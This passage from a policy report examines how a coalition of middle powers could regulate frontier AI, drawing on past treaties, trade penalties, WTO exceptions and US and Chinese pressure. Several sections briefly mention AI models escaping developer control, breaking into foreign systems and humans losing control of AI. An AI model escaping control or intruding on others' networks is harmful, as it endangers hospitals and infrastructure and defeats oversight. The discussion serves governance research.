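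More than 170 parties have joined the protocol, including the EU. Of the Miami Group, Uruguay ratified in 2011, but the other five hadn't joined by 2025. An American seed company still has to follow the law of an importing country that requires prior consent, because its seeds have to pass through that country's customs. The protocol is less useful in a dispute with a government that stayed out. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled against Europe's delays in approving modified crops. It declined to take the protocol into account because the United States, Canada and Argentina, which had brought the case, weren't parties.

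### Reinterpreting an existing treaty: Doha

The dispute over drug patents began with the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which weaker states had already accepted. It requires members to protect patents for at least 20 years. By 2001, huge numbers of people in southern Africa were dying of AIDS, and most couldn't afford the patented drugs. Abungu and colleagues describe how South Africa led other developing countries in arguing that public health should come before patents.

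In June 2001 the African Group and 17 other countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, submitted a joint paper to the WTO. They asked members to confirm that TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, already allowed governments to protect public health, for example through compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent. WTO ministers agreed at Doha on 14 November 2001. They also confirmed that each government may decide on what grounds to issue such a licence, so it doesn't have to wait for an emergency.

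The WTO works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the declaration. But it wanted a new round of trade talks, which also needed the developing countries' consent. Its own position had also become awkward that autumn, when it threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic after letters containing anthrax killed several Americans. Lawyers have debated the declaration's exact legal status, but no member had to ratify it, because it interpreted a treaty that already bound them all.

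The declaration immediately helped countries with a drug industry. A country without one couldn't use a compulsory licence in the same way because it had no local company to license, and TRIPS limited exports from countries that had one. The WTO created an export mechanism in August 2003 and agreed in 2005 to make it permanent. Under the mechanism, the importing government must name the drug and the exact quantity it needs. The exporter must make the pills look different from the ordinary version, and governments must stop people from reselling them in richer markets.

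Only Rwanda is known to have completed an import this way. It notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted an AIDS drug from the Canadian company Apotex. The first delivery arrived 14 months later and a second followed in 2009. Bolivia tried to import COVID-19 vaccines from another Canadian manufacturer in 2021, but Canada never issued the licence.

The rest of the declaration was more useful, partly because countries could use it as a threat. Brazil had long used the possibility of a compulsory licence to negotiate lower prices. In 2007 it issued one for the AIDS drug efavirenz and bought Indian copies for less than a third of the original price. Rwanda had the same legal right, but Brazil had the officials, manufacturers and large market to use it. A coalition on AI could easily end up with the same imbalance if it won all its members the right to examine frontier models but only India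 had people who could do it.

### A ban without its targets: the 2017 nuclear treaty

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in exchange for other states' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Mexico and Brazil had seats on the committee that drafted the treaty and drew on what they had learned at Tlatelolco, according to CSIS's *Latin America Has Offered a Response to Nuclear Uncertainty*. Non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, helped secure the disarmament clause.

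The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially lasted 25 years, so non-nuclear states could bargain for disarmament by threatening to withhold an extension. They lost that leverage in 1995, when South Africa, which had dismantled its own weapons, helped broker a deal in which members extended the treaty indefinitely in return for stronger reviews and new promises on disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. An AI agreement would give its weaker members more lasting influence if the benefits to frontier powers expired every few years unless members renewed them.

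Frustration with the lack of disarmament led to a different strategy, a treaty that bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state boycotted the negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one against and one abstention. It entered into force on 22 January 2021.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires far more of nuclear powers than the Treaty of Tlatelolco does. Under the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a state that joins must declare whether it has nuclear weapons and whether another state keeps any on its territory. Russia could join at any time but would have to destroy its arsenal under a binding schedule, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Russian Federation*. Russia had 5,449 warheads at the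 start of 2025. The treaty has no separate protocol under which Russia could promise only to reduce its arsenal, or only never to use nuclear weapons against a member.

The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The treaty now has 75 parties, far fewer than the 122 states that voted for it, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. They also called on nuclear-armed states, which have no duty to comply, to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early-warning systems.

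Supporters argue that the treaty changes opinion even among governments that reject it. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that Britain opened an inquiry into its nuclear-test veterans just before the conference, and that France extended compensation to people harmed by its tests. The timing suggests the treaty may have played a part, but veterans in both countries had campaigned for decades, and neither step removes a weapon. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) predicts that the treaty's impact will build gradually. That is a reasonable hope for a moral norm, but gradual influence would be of little use against a danger from AI that may arrive within a few years.

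### What the stronger states stood to lose

| Agreement | Cost to the stronger states | What the weaker states controlled | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Low: they could still defend the region from outside it | Their own territory | All the outside powers ratified |
| Bamako | Moderate: more expensive waste disposal | Their ports, in principle | The EU stopped legal exports, but illegal dumping continued |
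| Cartagena | Moderate: slower exports | Access to their markets | The EU joined, but most of the Miami Group didn't |
| Doha | Moderate: lower drug revenue in poorer countries | Consent to new trade talks | Every WTO member agreed |
| 2017 nuclear ban | Very high: their entire arsenals | Nothing the nuclear states needed | None joined |

The number of countries behind an agreement mattered surprisingly little. The 2017 nuclear weapons ban passed with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state accepted it, while only 21 countries negotiated Tlatelolco and five nuclear-armed states made commitments under it. How much the stronger states had to give up seems to explain more. They accepted Tlatelolco's protocols because the promises required little of them, and the Doha Declaration because they wanted something from the countries asking for it.

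Divisions among the stronger states also helped. European support made the Cartagena Protocol possible, and after four nuclear powers had ratified Protocol II, the fifth had little reason to stay out. But commitments achieved little where nobody could check or enforce them, as the Falklands war and the dumping in Abidjan showed. Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and they come from decades when the United States was more interested in multilateral treaties than it is now.

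### How far the cases apply to AI

All five agreements covered physical goods that people could find, such as missiles, drums of waste, sacks of seed and boxes of pills. But developers can train a frontier model entirely outside the coalition's territory, and the model can cause harm inside it without anything being shipped there. The breach of Hugging Face involved no exported product that a regulator could have refused.

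Prior consent could still work for models that companies want to sell. The developer would send its test results to the coalition's institute, and members would decide whether to consent before the release. Cartagena's 270 days would be far too long, because a developer may replace a model within that time. Six weeks, the time allowed earlier for one evaluation, would be more realistic.

Article 17 of the protocol is less famous but is a better precedent for accidents. It requires a government that learns of an escaped modified organism to notify any country the organism might seriously affect. An AI version could require the US or Chinese government to pass on, within 72 hours, a developer's report that a model had broken into foreign systems or escaped the developer's control. The warning wouldn't prevent the first intrusion, but it could give a hospital in Jakarta time to disconnect its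 network before a second one.

The no-use promise in Tlatelolco's Protocol II is harder to adapt to AI. A president can decide not to launch a missile, but has no such direct control over whether a private company's model escapes. A frontier power would have to promise to regulate its developers, for instance by requiring tests before they use a new model internally. That would be much more burdensome than a promise of restraint, and members couldn't check compliance from outside.

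Coalition members could promise to allow no secret training runs on their territory and to open suspicious sites to inspection. In exchange, they could ask the United States and China for incident notices and test results. Each power has reason to worry about what the other, or a terrorist group, might do with a large data centre in Malaysia. The United States supported the Treaty of Tlatelolco partly for a similar reason, to keep Soviet missiles out of Latin America. However, it can already use export licences to get part of what it wants from the coalition's offer, so the offer may not be enough to persuade it.

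A method like the one used at Doha would avoid new ratifications. The United States and China have both ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing such weapons. At the convention's next review conference, due by the end of 2027, the coalition could propose an agreed understanding that this duty includes testing frontier models for their ability to help make a biological weapon. Either country could block the proposal because the conference works by consensus, but a government would find it awkward to argue that the convention is irrelevant to a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon. The understanding would not cover hacking or loss of control.

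A waiver like Tlatelolco's could also improve the coalition's own treaty. If Brazil and Kenya could waive the 20 percent threshold for the reporting clause alone, they would owe each other incident reports as soon as both had ratified. The threshold would still apply to more demanding duties, such as shutting developers out of their markets. To discourage states from ratifying but remaining unbound, as Brazil did for 26 years under Tlatelolco, the coalition's treaty could deny votes and shared test results to any state that ratified without accepting at least one duty.

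A separate protocol for frontier powers could let each government accept some of the requests below and refuse others.

| Request to a frontier power | Closest precedent | What it would give up | How members could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report escapes and serious incidents within 72 hours | Cartagena, Article 17 | Some secrecy | Compare with victims' reports |
| Make developers obtain consent before selling a new model in member countries | Cartagena's prior consent | Some sales, and time | See what is on sale |
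| Never use AI agents against members' hospitals or power grids | Tlatelolco, Protocol II | A military option | Trace attacks, often without certainty |
| Stop training models above a capability limit | The 2017 nuclear ban | A central part of its AI industry | Inspect sites inside the frontier power |

The frontier powers are most likely to accept the reporting duty, because each could be harmed by an incident that starts in the other. Even so, they could take years to join. The United States ratified Protocol II a little over four years after Tlatelolco opened for signature, and the Soviet Union took almost 12. At those speeds, if the coalition opened its protocol in March 2028, one frontier power would join in mid-2032 and the other in early 2040. The coalition could shorten the wait by letting a government apply the reporting duty provisionally from the day it signs.

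A limit on training frontier AI would be the most valuable commitment and by far the hardest to get. A government that expects the technology to determine its military and economic future would see the request much as Russia sees the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which it has refused to join.

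## Using trade penalties against states that build dangerous AI

If a frontier power refused every request to limit training, the coalition could try to pressure it with trade penalties. The most developed plan for this is a draft agreement from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, which is also the source of the 20 percent participation threshold. Under the agreement, middle powers would impose growing penalties on any state that kept working towards superintelligence, including the United States and China. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan for honestly describing what coercion would take, but calls it "an outright impossible sell".

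### The penalties in order

Under the plan, members would first control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The plan cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. But almost every country has joined that convention, so its restrictions affect very few states, whereas the two largest AI producers would initially be outside this coalition.

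Further penalties would depend on what a state does. If it pursued dangerous AI research outside an agreed verification system, members would first tighten their export controls. They would then impose targeted sanctions, which might freeze a developer's assets, followed by broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the penalty for crossing each red line in advance, so a state would know the consequences before crossing one. All members would impose the penalty together, which would make it harder for the target to single out one of them for retaliation.

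In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

The hope is that the coalition would rarely need the harsher steps. As more countries joined, staying out would cost more. Eventually, one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first.

### Why the authors want to act early

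The case for urgency depends on AI systems taking over AI research. Suppose country A's models make its researchers twice as fast, while country B's models make its own researchers one and a half times as fast. In a year, A does work that used to take two years and B does work that used to take a year and a half, so A gains six months on B. A then uses its better models to build the next ones, and the gap grows faster.

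*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, concludes that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage and the leader can overpower all other states. The paper also describes two other outcomes, in which humans lose control of the AI or a state that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader. Even a middle power allied with the winner would have no protection if the winner ignored its sovereignty.

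Smaller trade penalties may be enough if countries impose them early, because a government that thinks superintelligence is far away has less reason to sacrifice trade for it. Once the government believes it is close to winning the race to superintelligence, it may accept enormous temporary losses.

The model may overstate how far a leader can pull ahead, because research also needs chips, electricity and slow experiments, and rivals can steal or copy AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But the argument for acting early still holds as long as governments believe the lead might keep growing indefinitely.

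### The treaty that the penalties would support

The proposal would use trade penalties to push states into a verification system, and it suggests Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft treaty as a model.

| Article | Main rule |
|---|---|
| IV | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| V | Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips goes to a declared, monitored site within 120 days |
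| VI | Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory; members normally refuse to sell them to non-members |
| VII | Inspectors verify what the chips are doing |
| VIII | No research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| IX | Checks on researchers, including interviews and auditors inside selected organisations |

These rules are much stricter than the testing duties a coalition might write for itself. The ban on training starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's heavier duties. MIRI set the limit slightly below the level of strong models from August 2025 to allow for better algorithms.

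*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether anyone could verify such restrictions and whether states would accept the monitoring. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. But a satellite can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Until the frontier powers admitted inspectors, a coalition would often have to impose penalties based on incomplete evidence.

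The two plans also differ on who leads. MIRI's treaty makes the United States and China the only initial members of its Executive Council. The Council must agree unanimously to order an inspection, and it can amend the treaty without the consent of the other member countries. If India and Brazil forced the two powers into this treaty, they would hand control of it to the countries they had just penalised. To avoid that, India and Brazil would need to demand seats on the Council as a condition of lifting the penalties.

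### Who controls the supply of chips

Export controls work best when a few companies make something buyers can't get elsewhere. AI chips fit that description. MIRI lists Nvidia, which designs most of them; TSMC, which makes nearly all of the processors; and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the specialized memory that AI chips use. All six companies are based in high-income economies.

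Middle-income countries hold weaker positions. Malaysia tests and packages roughly 13 percent of the world's chips, but TSMC does much of the advanced packaging for AI processors in Taiwan. Factories in Mexico assemble many of the servers that American data centres use. A stoppage there would delay deliveries, but moving the work to other plants would be far easier than replacing ASML.

The coalition would therefore need the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, and all three have a lot to lose. Leicht calls it "economically suicidal" for countries to use their position in the chip supply chain to halt AI development. Forethought, a research group, recommends that rich democracies do almost the opposite and use America's need for their help against China as a bargaining tool. Their leverage may shrink within a few years as the superpowers build their own supply chains.

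Restrictions on AI services would suit middle-income members better, because they have many users and wouldn't need the help of any chip-making country.

### Whether trade law allows it

WTO rules generally forbid export bans and discrimination between members. A coalition that blocked American AI services but admitted Indian ones would probably break those rules unless an exception applied.

The security exception lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. One covers supplies for a military establishment, which might include chips for military AI. Another covers "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether such an emergency existed, and described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general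 instability around a state. Russia met that test in its dispute with Ukraine. In 2022, panels found that the United States had not met the test when it imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium.

Penalties for crossing a red line would be easier to justify as a response to an emergency than automatic restrictions on every non-member. If a government knowingly continued a project whose models had escaped and damaged foreign hospitals, the coalition could point to a real international crisis. It would struggle to show that a country such as Switzerland had created an emergency by not signing a treaty.

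The United States would be in an awkward position if it sued, because it has long argued that each government alone decides what its security requires. China might be the more serious opponent, because it belongs to an alternative appeals system along with Brazil, Malaysia and the EU, and could obtain a final ruling against any of them.

Another exception allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. It would fit a rule barring any model that fails a safety test, wherever the developer is based. A coalition could defend that rule more easily than a ban based on coalition membership, and the developer could get back into the market by fixing the model. The health exception would do much less to justify a general embargo on cars and soybeans.

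### Whether building AI can justify self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice has reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Training a model is not a use of force, even if the model could later cause a catastrophe.

Some governments accept a right to strike first when an attack is about to happen. Under the traditional standard, which comes from an 1837 incident involving an American ship called the *Caroline*, the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, and leave no time for deliberation. A training run that could produce a dangerous model next year would not meet that standard, though it might be met if a government were already using a model to attack another country's power grid.

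MIRI's treaty also relies on Article 51. Its Article XII would allow sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort, normally after trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state using force would have to publish its conditions for stopping. MIRI cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These show that states do attack programmes they consider dangerous, but don't make such attacks lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it.

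Members couldn't solve this problem by agreeing on a wider definition, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties and a treaty can't take away the rights of states that haven't joined it. It would also be hard to persuade the drafting countries to accept the clause, because India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has opposed broad readings of Article 51.

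The military threat wouldn't be very believable either. India is the only one of the five with nuclear weapons, and few people would expect it to start a nuclear war over a data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that enforcing limits on AI by threatening missile strikes could lead to nuclear escalation. The coalition would do better to leave the clause out. Its members would still have whatever right of self-defence the Charter gives them, and the treaty would be easier to sign.

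### What an embargo would cost

Suppose India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya reached the last step and stopped all goods trade with the United States. The table uses American trade figures for 2024, before the tariff increases of 2025. It assumes that exporters on both sides would find other buyers for 70 percent of their lost sales.

| Members taking part | US exports to them | Their exports to the US | US loss in a year | Members' loss in a year |
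|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five countries | $130 billion | $211 billion | $39 billion (0.13% of GDP) | $63 billion (0.8% of GDP) |
| The five and the EU | $500 billion | $817 billion | $150 billion (0.5% of GDP) | $245 billion (0.9% of GDP) |

Without the EU, the embargo would hurt the countries imposing it about six times as much as the United States, relative to the size of their economies. With the EU, it would hurt them less than twice as much as the United States. These figures understate the American loss because they leave out services, and the United States exports more services than it imports. They also leave out shortages on both sides, such as a shortage of Indian generic medicines in the United States.

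Losses would vary widely between members. Malaysia would lose about $16 billion, or 3.7 percent of its GDP, compared with 0.6 percent for Brazil. Under the proposal, members would share the cost of retaliation, and they should share the cost of the embargo too. If the five countries shared it in proportion to GDP, the other four would have to pay Malaysia about $12 billion a year. That is roughly 800 times the annual budget estimated earlier for a pooled testing institute.

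### A government that expects to win

Even the larger embargo might not change an American president's mind. Over five years, it would cost the United States about 2.6 percent of one year's GDP. If the president thought that racing offered a 5 percent chance of an advantage worth a year's GDP, the expected gain would be 5 percent of a year's GDP, almost twice the cost. People who believe in decisive strategic advantage would value that advantage at far more than a year's GDP.

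The result changes if the president also believes that racing has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster costing a year's GDP. The expected gain from racing then falls to 2 percent of GDP, and the embargo would be enough to make stopping the better choice. Sanctions could therefore change a close decision, but they are a poor substitute for persuading leaders that the technology is dangerous.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports the idea that such a decision could be close. In its formal model of rival superpowers, a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, depending on each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is. According to the paper, however, the conditions for this currently look limited.

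Past sanctions have mostly failed, even though most targets had much smaller economies than the states punishing them. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted about a third of sanctions as at least partly successful, while the political scientist Robert Pape put the share below 5 percent. MIRI's treaty paper acknowledges that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and North Korea had far less to trade than the United States or China.

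MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, so other states would have to make it impossible for them to build it. That favours denying them chips over imposing broad trade penalties, but the coalition would then depend on the rich countries that control the chip supply.

### The authors' replies

Critics have objected that the United States or China may already be too close to superintelligence for economic pressure to work. The plan's proponents accept that this is reasonable and say it is why they included self-defence. They would be surprised if governments built the coalition quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. They think severe economic measures might still slow the superpowers' programmes if little time remained, while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. This reply relies heavily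 on the part of the plan with the weakest legal basis.

Defection is a harder problem. Leicht argues that the plan has no off-ramps and that members would gain a lot by abandoning it, and another critic noted that Washington could pressure members one at a time. The plan's proponents concede that their first version didn't address this, and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, though these could also deter countries from joining.

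Their main answer is that governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that joined for more superficial reasons might be easy to buy off. Leaders would be much harder to tempt if they believed that, even in the best case, a superpower with superintelligence would end their country's independence. That may be true, but the priorities that governments took to Geneva in July suggest that few are convinced yet. A ministry that wants more American chips is unlikely to support an embargo on the United States.

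## Keeping members in under outside pressure

A government can abandon a coalition without leaving it. It can postpone its AI bill, leave the regulator's posts empty, or license a model before anyone has tested it. An outside power may well prefer this to a public withdrawal, because it needs only a quiet promise from one minister. The outside power can also deal with members one at a time. Each member already has a reason to free ride on the others' efforts, and a tariff cut or a shipment of chips gives it another.

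Small risks of departure add up quickly across members and years. If each of the five drafting countries has a 90 percent chance of staying committed in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five are committed after three years is only 21 percent. If the yearly chance is 97 percent, the three-year chance is 63 percent. In practice, one departure makes the next more likely. If Malaysia stopped enforcing the rule, data-centre investors would ask Indonesia why it still enforced it.

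### The American trade agreements

Since October 2025 the United States has used trade talks to get other countries to make promises about their digital rules. By March 2026 it had signed "agreements on reciprocal trade" with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026).

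The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) has three digital clauses that matter for AI rules. Malaysia may not discriminate against American digital services. It must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". It also may not require American companies to give access to technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business.

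A rule that covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whoever trained it, should comply with the first clause, even though most of the companies affected would be American or Chinese. The second clause requires only consultation, and it may not apply to a safety treaty, which may not count as a digital trade agreement. The third clause is the main obstacle, because if Malaysia let a developer sell a model only after testers had received a version without safeguards, the developer could argue that Malaysia was forcing it to give access to its technology.

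The clause has an exception that lets a regulator demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination". That would cover an inquiry into a breach like the one at Hugging Face. It is much less clear that it covers routine testing of every new model, or that a model's weights count as source code. Malaysia's clause also exempts government purchases, so its ministries could still require full testing in their own contracts.

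World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026) and World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* reproduce the other two texts, which are similar but not identical.

| | Malaysia | Indonesia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new digital trade deal that threatens essential US interests | Consult Washington | "Communicate" with Washington | Consult Washington |
| Ban on demanding access to technology | Exempts specific investigations and government purchases | Exempts specific investigations and government purchases | Exempts specific investigations only |
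| American export controls | Align with all of them | Align with them | Align case by case, on request |
| Notice needed to leave | 180 days | 30 days | Six months |
| In force? | No sign that it is; a minister called it void in March 2026 | Not by October 2026 | Unclear |

Malaysia's digital minister told parliament in November 2025 that the country's trade agreement with the United States left it free to make its own decisions, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025). His claim fits the agreement's consultation clause but not its security clauses. If the United States restricted a Chinese AI service for security reasons and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to adopt an equivalent restriction or agree on a timetable for one.

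The Malaysia-US trade pact doesn't bind Malaysia until both governments confirm in writing that they have finished their legal procedures, as Malaysia's trade ministry explained (Malay Mail, *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices*, 2026). Before they had done so, the US Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the president couldn't use emergency powers to impose the tariffs on which the agreements were based. In March, Malaysia's trade minister declared the deal "null and void" (Malay Mail, *Johari*, 2026). A later government could still try to revive it.

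Indonesia's agreement is closer to taking effect. Okezone's *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen* (2026) reports that the government planned to amend and then ratify the text, and hoped to finish this year. On 7 October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described it as a proposed agreement. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) predicts that the technology clauses will outlast the tariff cuts, including one that would have Indonesia consult Washington about suppliers of networks and undersea cables that fail security standards.

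The other agreements were also slow to take effect. *Trade Agreement Updates Tariffs* (2026), a list for exporters by the Almond Board of California, shows that Argentina's and Bangladesh's were signed but not in force in May. Guatemala's still needed an approval in late July, according to Smith's *Luego de decisión sobre aranceles, Guatemala debe acelerar aplicación del Acuerdo* (2026).

The delay gives a coalition a chance to protect safety tests of AI models. Indonesia could ask to add a sentence to its amendment stating that the ban on demanding access to technology doesn't apply to these tests. Washington might refuse, but asking now would do Indonesia far less harm than disputing a binding text later.

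### Tariffs, chips and access to models

After the Supreme Court's ruling, the United States reimposed tariffs under other laws. After a temporary 10 percent tariff on nearly all countries expired in July, it introduced new duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that Washington considers unfair. The new duties, officially imposed over forced labour, are 10 percent for Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia and 12.5 percent for Thailand, Viet Nam, Singapore and the Philippines (Yusof 2026, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*).

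Indonesia's trade minister credits his country's lower tariff rate to its agreement with Washington (VietnamPlus' *US imposes 10% reciprocal tariff on Indonesian goods*). But Malaysia got the same rate four months after calling its own agreement void. Malaysia is also one of four countries eligible for a three-year zero tariff on set quantities of clothing and textiles made with American materials (Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Among Four Countries Eligible for Three-Year Zero Tariff*, 2026). Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* reports American warnings against abandoning signed deals, but so far Malaysia seems to have lost little by its defiance.

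Brazil has faced much heavier pressure. In July 2025 President Trump added 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian judges' orders to American social media companies. The same month, the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation, partly into digital trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* lists Brazil's extra tariff among those that ended after the Supreme Court's ruling, but the Trade Representative said in February 2026 that the investigation would continue. Brazil's courts didn't reverse course, and the country's total exports still rose in 2025, partly because other countries bought more.

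Canada, a richer country that depends far more on the American market, gave in. Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A coalition member's dependence on American customers is probably a better guide than its income to whether it will give in to pressure.

Chips give Washington a second way to apply pressure. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are all subject to the licensing rule of November 2026, so American officials can delay a data centre without announcing a sanction. The trade agreements state openly that if a country cooperates on security, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" in administering its export controls. Cambodia has already benefited. In February 2026 the Commerce Department removed it from the arms-embargo list, in line with the trade deal, though other restrictions remain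 (Mondaq, *Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*).

Washington can also withhold AI models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June 2026 directive cut off foreigners. The US government also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly for a time. It lifted both restrictions, but even countries on good terms with Washington had lost access, so a country offered access in return for leaving a coalition would have reason to doubt that the access would last.

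### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. It has 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Japan and South Korea joined early, India in February 2026, and the EU in late June after France initially objected. Members can benefit from it, for example through protection if China restricts mineral exports.

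The United States could also treat membership in the group as a sign of disloyalty. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI. The draft described joining Pax Silica as a commitment that a country couldn't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings says the immediate target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Chinese-led body founded in July, because Kazakhstan had joined both. But the draft doesn't name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a coalition with no connection to China. It isn't publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

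If Washington did enforce such a rule, the drafting group could split. India is in Pax Silica, while Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya appear on the published list of founders of the Chinese-led organisation. The five could reduce this risk by limiting their treaty to testing models and reporting accidents, which would not duplicate the work of a supply-chain group. Buying chips and minerals together would overlap with that work.

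### What China offers

China relies more on offers than on tariffs in dealing with these countries. Its 5,000 AI training places would help ministries that have almost no technical staff. Chinese lenders also finance digital infrastructure, such as the national data centre that Huawei built at Konza in Kenya. An upgraded trade agreement between China and ASEAN took effect on 1 December 2026, with new provisions on digital trade and on recognising each other's product tests. UA.News' *Updated China-ASEAN free trade agreement takes effect* puts trade in goods between the two sides at more than $1 trillion in 2025.

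Cheap open models may be the most effective inducement. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models cost users very little. They are also harder to take away than an American subscription, because a ministry that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Beijing decides. China could still withhold the next version, and members that rely on these releases will be reluctant to limit them even without pressure from Beijing.

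China also threatens countries over their agreements and policies. In November 2025 its commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" to Malaysia about the agreement with the United States. Australia's experience is a closer precedent for safety rules. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Within weeks China imposed duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley, and China later restricted wine, coal and other goods. Barley and coal exporters mostly found other buyers, but winemakers suffered for years. A coalition whose testers found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model could expect similar trade restrictions.

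### Pressure from within

Even without outside pressure, members would have reasons to weaken the rule. A finance minister can see the jobs that a data centre brings but not a pandemic that was prevented. Members also compete for the same investors. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres, and Malaysia has built its lead in Johor by approving projects quickly. If only one of them required reports on large training runs, the other could use the lack of a requirement to attract investors. They should introduce that requirement on the same day, or begin with one that investors would barely notice, such as incident reporting.

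A new government can also reverse its predecessor's commitments. Argentina accepted an invitation to join BRICS in August 2023. Javier Milei won the presidency in November and declined the invitation in December, days before membership was due to begin. In the sample plan, Kenya votes in August 2027, while other governments are still commenting on the draft treaty. Indonesia and India hold elections in the first half of 2029, just before the ratification deadline. A statute protects the rule better than a minister's signature, because the next government has to repeal it in public. Briefing opposition parties before the vote also helps.

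Disputes over who gets what can stall a coalition even when no one outside opposes it. Brookings describes EU governments still arguing over where to put shared computing power, whose company should lead and who should pay. The EU didn't open its tender for up to seven very large AI computing sites until July 2026, nearly 18 months after announcing the programme. Five countries on three continents, with no common budget, would probably find it harder to agree on a site. Renting capacity in two or three places would avoid some of the argument.

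### Should the coalition restrain AI or acquire it?

Some of the sharpest criticism of a coalition comes from people who agree that AI is dangerous. Leicht, who called the trade-penalty plan an impossible sell, thinks middle powers damage their own interests when they use domestic rules to restrain frontier developers. He would have them regulate how banks, hospitals and others use AI within their borders instead. They have full authority over such uses and can often act without provoking Washington. A rule aimed at frontier developers might have no effect on training in California, and if a developer chose to skip the market because of it, local hospitals would go without the best tools for defending their networks.

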